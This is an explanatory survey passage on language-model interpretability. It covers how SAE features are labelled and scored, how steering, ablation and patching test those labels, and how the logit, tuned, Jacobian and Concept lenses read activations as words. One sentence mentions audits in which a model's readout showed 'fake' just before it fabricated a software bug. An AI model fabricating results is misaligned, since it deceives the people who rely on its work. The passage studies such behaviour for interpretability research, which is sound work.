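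Karne suggests that features are less reliable on text that was rarer in the model's training data. Russian makes up 6–7% of web pages and Serbian less than 0.3%, most of it probably in Latin script. The results follow this order, but three languages are too few to establish the cause. Some misses may be less serious than they look. A miss is counted even if the feature was active earlier in the sentence, and a related feature may have been active instead, as in absorption.

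A better labelling model alone would probably not solve the problem. Labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite gave nearly the same ratio between the scripts, 1.35 and 1.36 at layer 53. The labels name real concepts, but they don't show how reliably the feature tracks them. Labelling systems could add this information if they drew their examples from several languages, producing labels such as "Olympic athletes, less reliably in Serbian".

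### One label for many features

A label can also be accurate but fail to distinguish a feature from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two language models. The experts used only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. According to the experts' notes, some of these were active in algebra, some in several languages, and others predicted words such as "are" and "were".

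Identifying one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5, bits of information. The labels provide 6.65 bits on average, which leaves 2.85 bits, equivalent to a choice among about seven features. So if a paper reports that a model uses "a plural nouns feature", readers also need to know which one.

The usual scores can't detect this, because they test each label against one feature at a time. McCann proposes comparing the feature with others that are often active on the same texts. A judge would see one text that activates only the labelled feature and one that activates only its neighbour, and would decide which fits the label better. If "plural nouns" fits both features, the judge will choose correctly about half the time. McCann has not yet run this test. An easier proposal is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label, but this seems too crude.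 It would cut the score for "plural nouns" by a factor of 101, and a labeller could avoid the penalty by slightly rewording each label.

The figure of 82.1% may not be typical, because many of the labelled features concern the same few points of grammar, which makes repetition more likely. Some repetition is harmless, since a model may represent the same concept in several layers, and 60 of the 106 repeated labels appear in more than one layer. But McCann counted only exact matches, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different labels. McCann expects automatically written labels to repeat even more often, but did not measure this.

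### Bad label or bad feature?

A label may be wrong because it is imprecise or because its feature has no clear pattern. Rewriting the label can fix only the first problem, for which retraining the dictionary is unnecessary. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four scores meant to tell the two problems apart.

| Score | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Do texts that a language model writes from the label activate the feature more than random texts? |
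| Responsiveness | Do natural texts that contain the concept activate it more than natural texts that don't? |
| Purity | Do its strongest activations occur only on texts that contain the concept? |
| Faithfulness | Does steering with the feature make the model write more about the concept? |

Clarity and responsiveness equal |2 × AUROC − 1|, so random guessing gives 0 and perfect separation gives 1.

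One feature in their study is active on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Texts written from that label rarely use the expression, so clarity is low. The natural texts that activate the feature do contain the word "belt", so responsiveness and purity are high. This combination indicates a good feature with an imprecise label. Another feature had a label that correctly named its main concept, but its purity was low because the feature also responded strongly to unrelated things. Low purity alone doesn't show that a feature is mixed in this way, because purity also falls when a label is too broad and many of the texts that fit it barely activate the feature.

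Puri and colleagues found that imprecise labels were common. When they replaced Neuronpedia's labels with their own for an SAE with about 16,000 features, average clarity rose from 0.43 to 0.57 and purity from 0.60 to 0.69. Only the labels had changed, so the old ones must have lowered the scores by that much. With the new labels, SAE features had higher purity than neurons in the same model (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). Clarity was lower still, at 0.46, in an SAE with about 65,000 features. Puri and colleagues think larger SAEs divide concepts so finely that each one is harder to put into words.

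Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, attribute most failures to the features instead. Their software helps experts sort features into five categories. The first is for features with good labels. The next two are for features whose labels miss a pattern, either in spelling or grammar or in the context. The last two are for faulty features, which either activate noisily with no coherent pattern or arbitrarily divide one concept with another feature. Three interpretability researchers each sorted about 100 features from an SAE for Gemma-2-9B by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to all 16,384 features.

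In the researchers' results, 45–51% of the features were well explained and 43–46% were noisy. Only 5–9% had a label that missed a pattern. Arbitrary divisions were rare, but the experts could find them only by comparing features in pairs, because each label looked accurate by itself. For example, one feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated a different feature.

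These percentages are rough. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a more careful sorting of 233 features, which one of them had prepared with a language model's help. The average F1 over the five categories was only 0.37 to 0.41 for each expert's results, and 0.62 when they combined all three. A rule that used only automatic scores reached 0.36. Most of the errors came from the classifier, but the experts themselves also reported noisy activation more often than a missed pattern, with 61 verdicts against 20.

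"Noisy" may also be the wrong description for some features. The experts judged each feature mainly from examples of text that activated it, so a feature best described by its effect on the output could seem to have no pattern. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and Parkhamchuk and Payne's work suggests that such features aren't rare.

The two studies also disagree partly because they use different standards for a good label. "Belt" matches every example that contains "under someone's belt", so an expert using DECODE could reasonably mark that feature as well explained. FADE would give the same label a low clarity score. Writing new texts from the labels of the well-explained features would show how many have the same problem.

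## Does the network use the direction as its label says?

To find out whether later layers use a direction as its label says, researchers change the activation along it while the model runs.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Besides steering, researchers use ablation, which removes the activation's component along the direction, and patching, which replaces that component with its value from a run on another input, called the source. For an activation h and a direction v of length one:

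steering: h′ = h + αv

ablation: h′ = h − (v · h)v

patching: h′ = h + (v · h_source − v · h)v

If v is (1, 0), h is (2, 5) and the source activation is (6, 1), then steering with α = 10 gives (12, 5), ablation gives (0, 5) and patching gives (6, 5).

Steering shows what a direction can make the model do, sometimes at strengths that no real input produces, as with the Golden Gate Bridge direction. Ablation tests whether the model's ordinary output depends on the direction. However, setting the component along the direction to 0 can take the activation outside its usual range. If the component normally lies between 8 and 12, replacing it with the average of 10 is a fairer test.

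Patching tests whether a component carries the information that distinguishes two inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying part of the activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", that part probably carries information about location. If the label "location" is right, the patch also shouldn't change the model's answer about when the Colosseum was built. Similar interventions can test other kinds of label, for example by swapping the directions of two vocabulary words, or by editing a description written in sentences and turning it back into an activation.

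### Editing one SAE feature

An SAE's copy of an activation is never exact. If a researcher changes one feature's strength and then puts the edited copy into the model, the activation also loses everything that the SAE failed to rebuild. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that keeps this error:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here z lists the original feature strengths, z′ lists the edited ones, and D is the table of writing directions. Suppose the activation is (3, 4, 2), and the SAE rebuilds it as (3, 4, 0) from two features with strengths 3 and 4. Removing the feature that writes along (1, 0, 0) should give (0, 4, 2). If the researcher uses the edited reconstruction, the result is (0, 4, 0), and any change in the output could come from the loss of the 2 in the third entry.

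If an edit leaves all the strengths unchanged, the formula returns h exactly, but the copy is still (3, 4, 0). An SAE's copy can make a model perform much worse, so the copy's error can easily affect the output more than the feature does.

### Controls

Almost any large enough change to an activation will change the output, so researchers need to compare the labelled direction with others. In the simplest comparison, they add a random direction of equal length. If removing a "deception" direction makes a model's answers more honest, but equally large random changes do so just as often, the result is no evidence for the label.

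In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) amplify the labelled feature and two random features until each shifts the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount. A judge then reads the three sets of generated text and picks the one that fits the label. Matching the size of the effect makes this a stricter test of meaning, because a feature can't pass just by having a strong effect.

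Researchers also need to measure off-target effects. If removing the "deception" direction makes the model worse at arithmetic, either the label covers only part of what the direction does or the edit has damaged the model generally. Researchers can also restrict the edit to values that occur naturally, as patching does by copying a value from a real run. This makes the value along the direction realistic, but the edited activation as a whole can still be one the network never produces.

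### A patch that uses the wrong route

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can change the output through a route the network doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. Changing the second would change the output, but it is 0 on every input.

Patching along (1, 1)/√2 from the source (1, 0) into the base (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The source's component along this direction is about 0.71 and the base's is about −0.71, so the patch adds about 1.41 times the direction, which is (1, 1). No real input activates the second coordinate, but the patch raises it from 0 to 1, and the output changes as if the network had used the direction to represent the concept. Copying the whole source activation would give (1, 0), which leaves the output unchanged.

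Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence about Mary and John going to a store, which stops at "John gave a bottle of milk to", and correctly continues with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) pass along the position of the repeated name, while a feed-forward layer between them contributes little. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction in this layer with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as desired.

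Patching along the trained direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log odds, by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect of patching fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the same step reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%, and further experiments supported the view that the model uses that direction.

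Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such results illusions. They use a small network from the original paper to argue that the test can reject good directions. The network turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second entry plus the third. The direction (0, 0, 1) carries the signal, since patching along it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along this gives an output of only 1.8.

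The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, returns the output to 5, and the good direction passes. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, so the test still doesn't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the activation space would swap the two directions' roles. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix different components of the model.

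Wu and colleagues also think the search for a direction in GPT-2 found nothing, because patching along the resulting direction switched the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. They point out that a drop in the probability of the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as a reduction of about 50% in log odds. That is true, but GPT-2 started with average odds of about 33 to 1 in favor of the correct name. A 46.7% reduction in log odds from there would leave odds of about 6.5 to 1, which is a substantial effect even if the answer stays the same.

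### Comparing a part with the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose using the effect of patching the whole activation as a reference, because it involves no training. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching along perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. In the two-coordinate example, patching along (1, −1)/√2 gives (0, −1). The two perpendicular patches therefore change the output by 1 and −1, which add up to 0, the effect of patching the whole activation.

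A larger effect from patching is not evidence that a direction represents a concept more purely. Patching along one direction can change the output more than patching the whole activation only if the rest of the activation pushes the output back, and this can happen even when the network uses the concept. Suppose the concept changes the activation by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Patching the whole activation then changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by about 1.21, although (1, 0) is the concept's true direction.

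In six small language models, copying only the component of an activation along a direction trained with the usual form of DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. One example used a film review whose writer "cherished" the film. Copying the whole activation at that word in one middle layer moved the model's output 9% as far as replacing the entire review did, while copying only the component along the trained direction moved it 86% as far.

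The excess comes largely from the training objective, which rewards a larger effect without limit. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation, the directions' effects stayed close to it. Difference-of-means directions, which aren't trained on the output, also had effects close to it on most tasks. The problem is therefore more serious for directions optimised to change the output than for those computed from a contrast set.

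This comparison doesn't settle whether to call the excess an illusion. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as evidence of hidden causal structure, and Tanyel and Ayvaz accept that this is a question of interpretation. But if patching the whole activation has no effect at some point in the network, changing the output with one trained direction there is poor evidence that the network normally uses that direction. If patching the whole activation does change the output, that doesn't confirm a label either, because the patch copies everything that differs between the two inputs.

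### Directions that only seem idle

Ablation can lead to the opposite mistake, in which a direction that the network uses appears to do nothing. Suppose two coordinates are both 1 when a film review is negative and 0 otherwise, and the next layer outputs "negative" if their sum is at least 1. For a negative review, removing either coordinate leaves a sum of 1, so the output changes only if both are removed. A researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network used neither.

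The second route may be inactive until the first one fails. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues on backup components in language models. These components are normally inactive but take over when researchers ablate an earlier one. Researchers can prevent this by holding later components at the values they had in the unedited run, which lets them measure what the direction contributes when nothing compensates for its loss.

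When information travels along several routes at the same time, researchers have to ablate several directions together. The number of tests grows quickly, since 100 candidate features make 4,950 pairs and the information may be spread over more than two features. An ablation with no effect therefore shows only that the direction wasn't necessary for the model's output on the inputs tested.

### Detecting an input or promoting an output

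A feature can also fail a steering test because its label describes what activates it rather than what it makes the model write. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure these two roles separately. For each feature, they use the model's final linear map to find the 20 tokens whose scores its writing direction raises most. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much more likely the best-ranked token on the list becomes when they amplify the feature after a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".

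One feature in layer 8 of the model has forms of "primary" at the top of its list. Its input score is 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. With strong steering, the model repeats "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The label "the word 'primary'" correctly describes what the feature detects, but it would fail a test that checks the output for "primary". Another feature, in layer 22, has forms of "hair" at the top of its list, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with this feature at a suitable strength makes the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

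Few of the features sampled from two Gemma models scored highly on both the input and output measures. Features with high input scores were mostly in the first half of the layers, and those with high output scores were mostly in the last third. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. They may still be useful, because both scores depend on the vocabulary list, and a feature whose role is to pass information to other features may not favour any particular words.

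Some features need a label that describes both the text that activates them and their effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe one that is active on text about competition in business and finance and makes the word "war" more likely. It helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither "business competition" nor "war" would convey as a label on its own.

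In their experiments, labels based on activating examples usually predicted activations better, while labels based on the output usually predicted the effects of steering better. For Gemma-2, combining both kinds of evidence beat the best single method by 6–10 percentage points in both tests. Output-based labels also helped them write inputs that activated some features thought to be dead because nobody had found a text that activated them.

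### What steering benchmarks measure

If a label correctly describes a feature's effect, steering with the feature should make the model write about the labelled concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 concepts taken from Neuronpedia's SAE labels. A language model gave each steered reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a reply that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. *AxBench* separately tested how well each method detected the concept in text.

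| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen from tagged examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

SAE features did worse than differences of means on both tests, but the comparison put them at a disadvantage. The other methods used examples written to match each concept, whereas the SAE feature was chosen by its existing label, which could be wrong. When the researchers ignored the labels and chose whichever feature best detected the concept in the examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Many of the labels were therefore poor guides to which feature best detected a concept.

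Choosing features this way did not improve steering, which suggests that the features that best detect a concept are often not the ones that promote it. The contrast is even stronger for linear probes, which are excellent at detection but poor at steering, as one would expect if they find reading directions. With every method, stronger steering also made the model follow instructions less well.

Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test on the larger Gemma model and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The average score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another, gains of about 86% and 21%. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to the lower scores in the original AxBench study. Filtering removes concepts whose features steer badly, so these averages are not directly comparable with those of methods tested on all 500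 concepts.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether a steering method can make a model answer in a chosen language, using 70 parallel questions in each of 32 languages. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that differences of means scored 84.5 in the residual stream and 42.3 in SAE features on a combined measure of language and relevance. The selected settings used different layers, so the gap may not be due to the SAE alone. The gap also provides little evidence about labels, because differences of means can identify the relevant features from text in each language without anyone naming them.

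In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested the effect of labels more directly. They matched SAE features to the topic tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and steered the model with the best matches. On several sites, the steering scores came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but stayed below the scores for prompting. Unlike Arad and colleagues, they kept the SAE's reconstruction error in their edits. They also chose the best strength separately for each feature.

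Better labels explained only part of the improvement. When Jørgensen and Hansen used the original Neuronpedia labels, the features their method selected still steered better than random ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the choice of features matters, and that choosing those with the highest statistical scores is not best. Features whose directions resemble a probe's direction can be about as effective, probably because one concept has split across several of them.

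Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that successful steering can confirm a feature's "ground truth" label, since it doesn't depend on which texts a researcher examined. Steering can confirm that a feature promotes the labelled topic at the strength used. But they fixed each feature at a strength between 100 and 575 on every token, so their results don't show how the model uses the feature at its ordinary strengths. Failed steering doesn't prove a label wrong either, because the "primary" feature would fail this test even though its label correctly describes what it detects.

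## Can an activation be read off as words from the model's own vocabulary?

A language model's last step maps the final activation to a score for every token. A lens applies this map, sometimes with a correction, to an activation from an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Each direction belongs to a token from the start, so researchers don't have to collect a contrast set or guess a label for it. But the top token is still only a candidate label for what the activation represents, and it needs testing like any other.

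### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest version is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is the residual stream at one layer and position, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output, and W_U is the output matrix, which has one row per token. Multiplying by W_U gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing to h.

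*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, shows the readouts for Gemma 3 4B, a small model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", which can't be completed correctly without identifying the animal as a spider. In the lower layers shown, the top tokens were tentative completions such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29.

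The logit lens assumes that every layer stores a concept along the same direction the output matrix reads it from. This is roughly true near the end of the network, where few layers remain to change the activation. An early layer may store the concept along a different direction, which later layers convert to the one the output matrix reads. Suppose the output matrix reads "spider" along (1, 0) and "general" along (0, 1), but an early layer stores the idea of a spider along (0, 1). Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives the early activation (0, 1) a score of 0 for "spider" and 1 for "general". In real models, this mismatch can fill the early readouts with nonsense.

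Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens is meant to correct the mismatch. Each layer gets its own linear map and offset, both trained to make the readout match the model's final prediction. The tuned lens therefore predicts the answer well but is poor at showing the steps before it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared the lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100 by depth. On a prompt with "Mars" as the intermediate step and "red" as the answer, the tuned lens already gave "red" at layer 38. The logit lens found both words in the upper layers but returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens only because of its offset, which is the same for every input.

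### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It corrects the mismatch by measuring what later layers do to a small change in an activation. A Jacobian is a table of rates, which lists how much each entry of one vector changes when each entry of another increases slightly. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

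where t is the position of the change and t′ is the same position or any later one. The average runs over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The readout is then

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

In the example above, suppose the later layers, on average, add 3 to the first entry for each unit in the second, and otherwise leave both entries unchanged. J then turns (0, 1) into (3, 1), so "spider" scores 3 and "general" scores 1. If the later layers changed nothing on average, J would leave every vector unchanged, and the J-lens would be identical to the logit lens.

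The product W_U J_ℓ is a table with one row per token, and each row is a direction in the layer's activation space. In the example, the row for "spider" is (1, 3), and its dot product with (0, 1) is 3. A single calculation therefore gives every token a direction at every layer, which researchers can use for detection, steering or ablation.

Averaging over many texts helps separate what an activation generally leads the model to say from effects specific to one text. Suppose that strengthening the idea of a spider raises the score of "spider" by 2, 3 and 1 in three texts. It raises the score of "eight" by 3, 0 and 0, because only the first text includes a question about legs. The direction would seem to mean "eight" if we looked only at the first text, but on average it raises "spider" by 2 and "eight" by 1.

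Including later positions also matters. Anthropic invited outside experts to review the work and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). There, Neel Nanda gives the example of a model processing the name Michael Jordan. At "Jordan", the model retrieves "basketball", although that is unlikely to be the next word. A lens based only on the next token could easily miss this. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, versions of the J-lens limited to the current position were only slightly better than the logit lens, and Nanda attributes most of the full version's advantage to later positions.

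On the Gemma prompt about webs, "spiders" appeared in the J-lens readout at layer 21 and was the top word in layers 22 to 24, well before the logit lens found it. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top number in the readout was 21, then 42, then 49. Gurnee and colleagues also built six sets of prompts that required an unspoken intermediate word they knew in advance. The J-lens found these words more reliably than the other two lenses on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. Even a J-lens averaged over only ten texts beat both.

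### Swapping one word for another

A word in the readout could be a by-product that later layers ignore. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two words inside the activation:

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c)

V holds the two words' directions, V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and c lists how much of each direction the activation contains. If "soccer" lies along (1, 0, 0), "rugby" along (0, 1, 0), and the activation is (5, 1, 7), the swap gives (1, 5, 7). The swap leaves everything outside the plane of the two directions unchanged.

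In the simplest experiment, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the readout just before the answer, and when they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" one, the model answered "Rugby". This is weak evidence that the model had been using the "Soccer" direction to represent its choice, because the method selects directions that tend to make the model say a particular word.

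The spider experiment is more informative. The model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and swapping "spider" for "ant" in the model's activations changed the output to "6". "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and pushing the model to output "ant" would not produce "6". In another case, the planned last word of a rhyming couplet was "fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned word also affected the word before it.

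If a direction stands for France in general, the same swap should work for any question about France. Swapping France for China changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each.

| Test | Example | Counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
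| Silent choice, 14 categories | Soccer to rugby | New word in the top five outputs | 88% |
| Hidden step, 50 prompts | Spider to ant | New answer ranked first | 54% (Haiku 4.5), 70% (Sonnet 4.5), 70% (Opus 4.5) |
| One concept, several questions | France to China | New answer ranked first | 76 of 192 (40%), or 101 of 192 (53%) at double strength |

Success rates varied widely around the 40% average. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries, 34 of 96 with months and animals, and none of 48 with number words. Most failures occurred where the original word was weak in the readout. The model may represent small numbers along directions other than those of their tokens, or it may process them in a way that the J-lens doesn't capture. Some failures may also occur because Gurnee and colleagues use the same direction to read and write a word, though the best directions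 for the two can differ.

The swaps may also have succeeded because the "spider" direction contains a little of "8" and the "ant" direction a little of "6". The swap would then change the answer directly, without the model computing anything about ants. If so, swapping the animals should start to work at the same depth as swapping the numbers. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which counts against this explanation. But when Nanda repeated the experiment on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two kinds of swap were about equally effective on some of the prompts, so the explanation remains possible for those prompts.

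### What a list of words leaves open

A lens always returns a top word, even for noise. If the scores for 100,000 tokens were independent random numbers, the highest would typically be more than 4 standard deviations above the average. The risk of reading meaning into noise depends on whether the researcher chose the word in advance. The top ten words at 25 layers make 250 entries per position, and random rankings of 100,000 tokens would put a word chosen in advance among them at most 0.25% of the time. But a researcher who looks through 100 positions without a word in mind sees 25,000 entries and can probably make up a story from some of them. Even in the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found top words they couldn't make sense of, and they have not measured how often this happens.

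Some words in the readout may come from the linear approximation. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) built a related readout for models that answer questions about images. When they asked for an object's colour, the readout sometimes included "taxi" instead of "yellow", or the correct colour in another language. The model did not give such answers, so they attribute these words to the approximation. They removed these words by limiting the readout to the 200 words that the approximation rated most likely, on average, for that question.

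A word can also appear in the readout without affecting the model's current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages without naming their languages. With a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

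A model can also have information that doesn't appear as a word in the readout. When the model continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, so it must have been tracking their length. But no numbers appeared in the readout until the researchers asked about the length. Most of the variation in activations also lies outside the word directions.

Even a correct list doesn't show how its words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a question about a spider's legs or a story about eight spiders. In the researchers' audits, "fake" appeared both when a model was reading fabricated search results and when it was about to fabricate a software bug.

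Readouts from the first third of the network are mostly unintelligible, and it isn't clear whether the lens fails there or the layers contain nothing that the model could put into words. In an experiment that didn't rely on the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other. From about layer 38, where the readouts become meaningful, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This suggests that the model's processing changes at that depth, but earlier layers could still hold concepts in a form that the lens can't read.

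### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has no direction for "blackmail" or "black hole" if the model splits them into several tokens. It can show only "black", which could also be the start of "black coffee". Averaging the directions for "black" and "hole" loses their order. The lens can therefore show a phrase only if it happens to be a single token. In Qwen, Nanda found Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" in the readouts of ambiguous sentences, and preliminary evidence that these tokens help the model interpret the sentences.

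Gurnee and colleagues propose a template lens for longer words. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that the word would naturally continue. The researchers averaged the model's activations just before the word and calculated

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average for the word, μ is the average for all words, Σ is the covariance of the activations, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that stabilizes the calculation. This is a difference of means adjusted for how the activations vary, much like a linear probe. Swapping the templates for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the names' first tokens could not do this. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, because both learn from the model's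 upcoming output. It also needs a list of words in advance and a few hundred runs of the model for each word.

In August 2026 Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, presented a method without a fixed list, called Concept Lens. It takes high-ranking tokens from an ordinary lens as possible first tokens and asks the model to complete each one, given the original prompt. For a prompt that asks for the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the first token "black" leads to "black hole". To get a direction for this candidate, the method asks the model to remember "black hole" and then has it read the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The activations on that sentence, minus their usual background, give a vector v for the candidate. Its rank depends on

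cos(norm(J v), norm(J h))

where h is the activation under study and v has been converted to the same layer. A candidate therefore ranks highly only if its predicted effect on later layers resembles that of the activation, however likely the model was to propose it.

Gong and colleagues checked the vectors by splitting 500 ordinary single-token words in two, so that "airport" became "air" and "port". The vector for the split word was closest to the original word's J-lens direction in 98.0–99.8% of cases. They then tested the full method on 2,400 prompts in each of five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Concept Lens ranked the correct concept in the top ten in at least one middle layer for 36.6% of prompts when it started from the J-lens, and for 54.5% when it started from another token lens, R-lens. The figure for the template lens was 21.7%. Most failures came from the search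 for candidates. When the researchers added the correct concept to the candidate list, it reached the top ten for 80.2–98.8% of prompts, depending on the model and the lens.

The search relies heavily on the prompt. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept correctly 89.9% of the time, so a plausible candidate may reflect what anyone could infer from the text instead of what the activation contains. The ranking step is supposed to separate the two cases. In one pair of puzzles, the model answered "Noor is the youngest" both times, but Concept Lens returned "contradiction between the statements" for the puzzle that contained a contradiction and "youngest person" for the consistent one. A stricter test would rank one fixed list of candidates for both activations. Swapping the concept vectors moved the models' answers in the predicted directions, which is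 evidence that the models use at least some of those vectors.

### Failed and successful replications

The J-lens did worse than the logit lens in an independent test on GPT-2 small and medium, two much older models with 124 and 355 million parameters. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model itself would predict next. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Using five times as much text to calculate the Jacobian didn't change the result for the small model.

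This measure does not test the main claim for the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting Sonnet 4.5's next token through most of the network, and they take this as a sign that it reveals intermediate steps instead of the output. In the GPT-2 test, the J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens one to five positions further ahead, which is harder to dismiss because its formula explicitly includes later positions. But the test didn't look for unspoken intermediate words, which models this small may rarely form, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

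Results on larger models are more favourable. Nanda reports replicating the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, and Gong and colleagues obtained useful first tokens from the J-lens in all five of their models. Nobody has established how large a model must be for the J-lens to outperform the logit lens. Nanda expects the J-lens to help suggest hypotheses, but also to miss important concepts and produce many false positives.

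### Does the result follow from how models are trained?

Gurnee and colleagues go further and claim that the word directions form something like a global workspace. In the neuroscientific theory of that name, a small amount of information becomes available to many processes in the brain at once. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, wrote a commentary calling the work a landmark. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long accept that the model can report and reason with some representations much more readily than others, but they doubt that the evidence yet shows a unified workspace.

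Butlin and colleagues also point out that the J-lens selects directions for their effect on later output, so their widespread effects are not surprising. Gurnee and colleagues partly answer this. They computed directions for the hidden steps in 90 prompts from differences of means, without using the lens, and split each one into a part made from J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part usually accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the relevant J-lens components fixed, the remainder's effect fell to 6%. This shows that the model's answers depend mostly on the J-lens part, but a method that selects influential directions would favour that part anyway. The Spanish experiment is a better reply, because directions that were merely influential should have disrupted the continuation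 as well as the answers.

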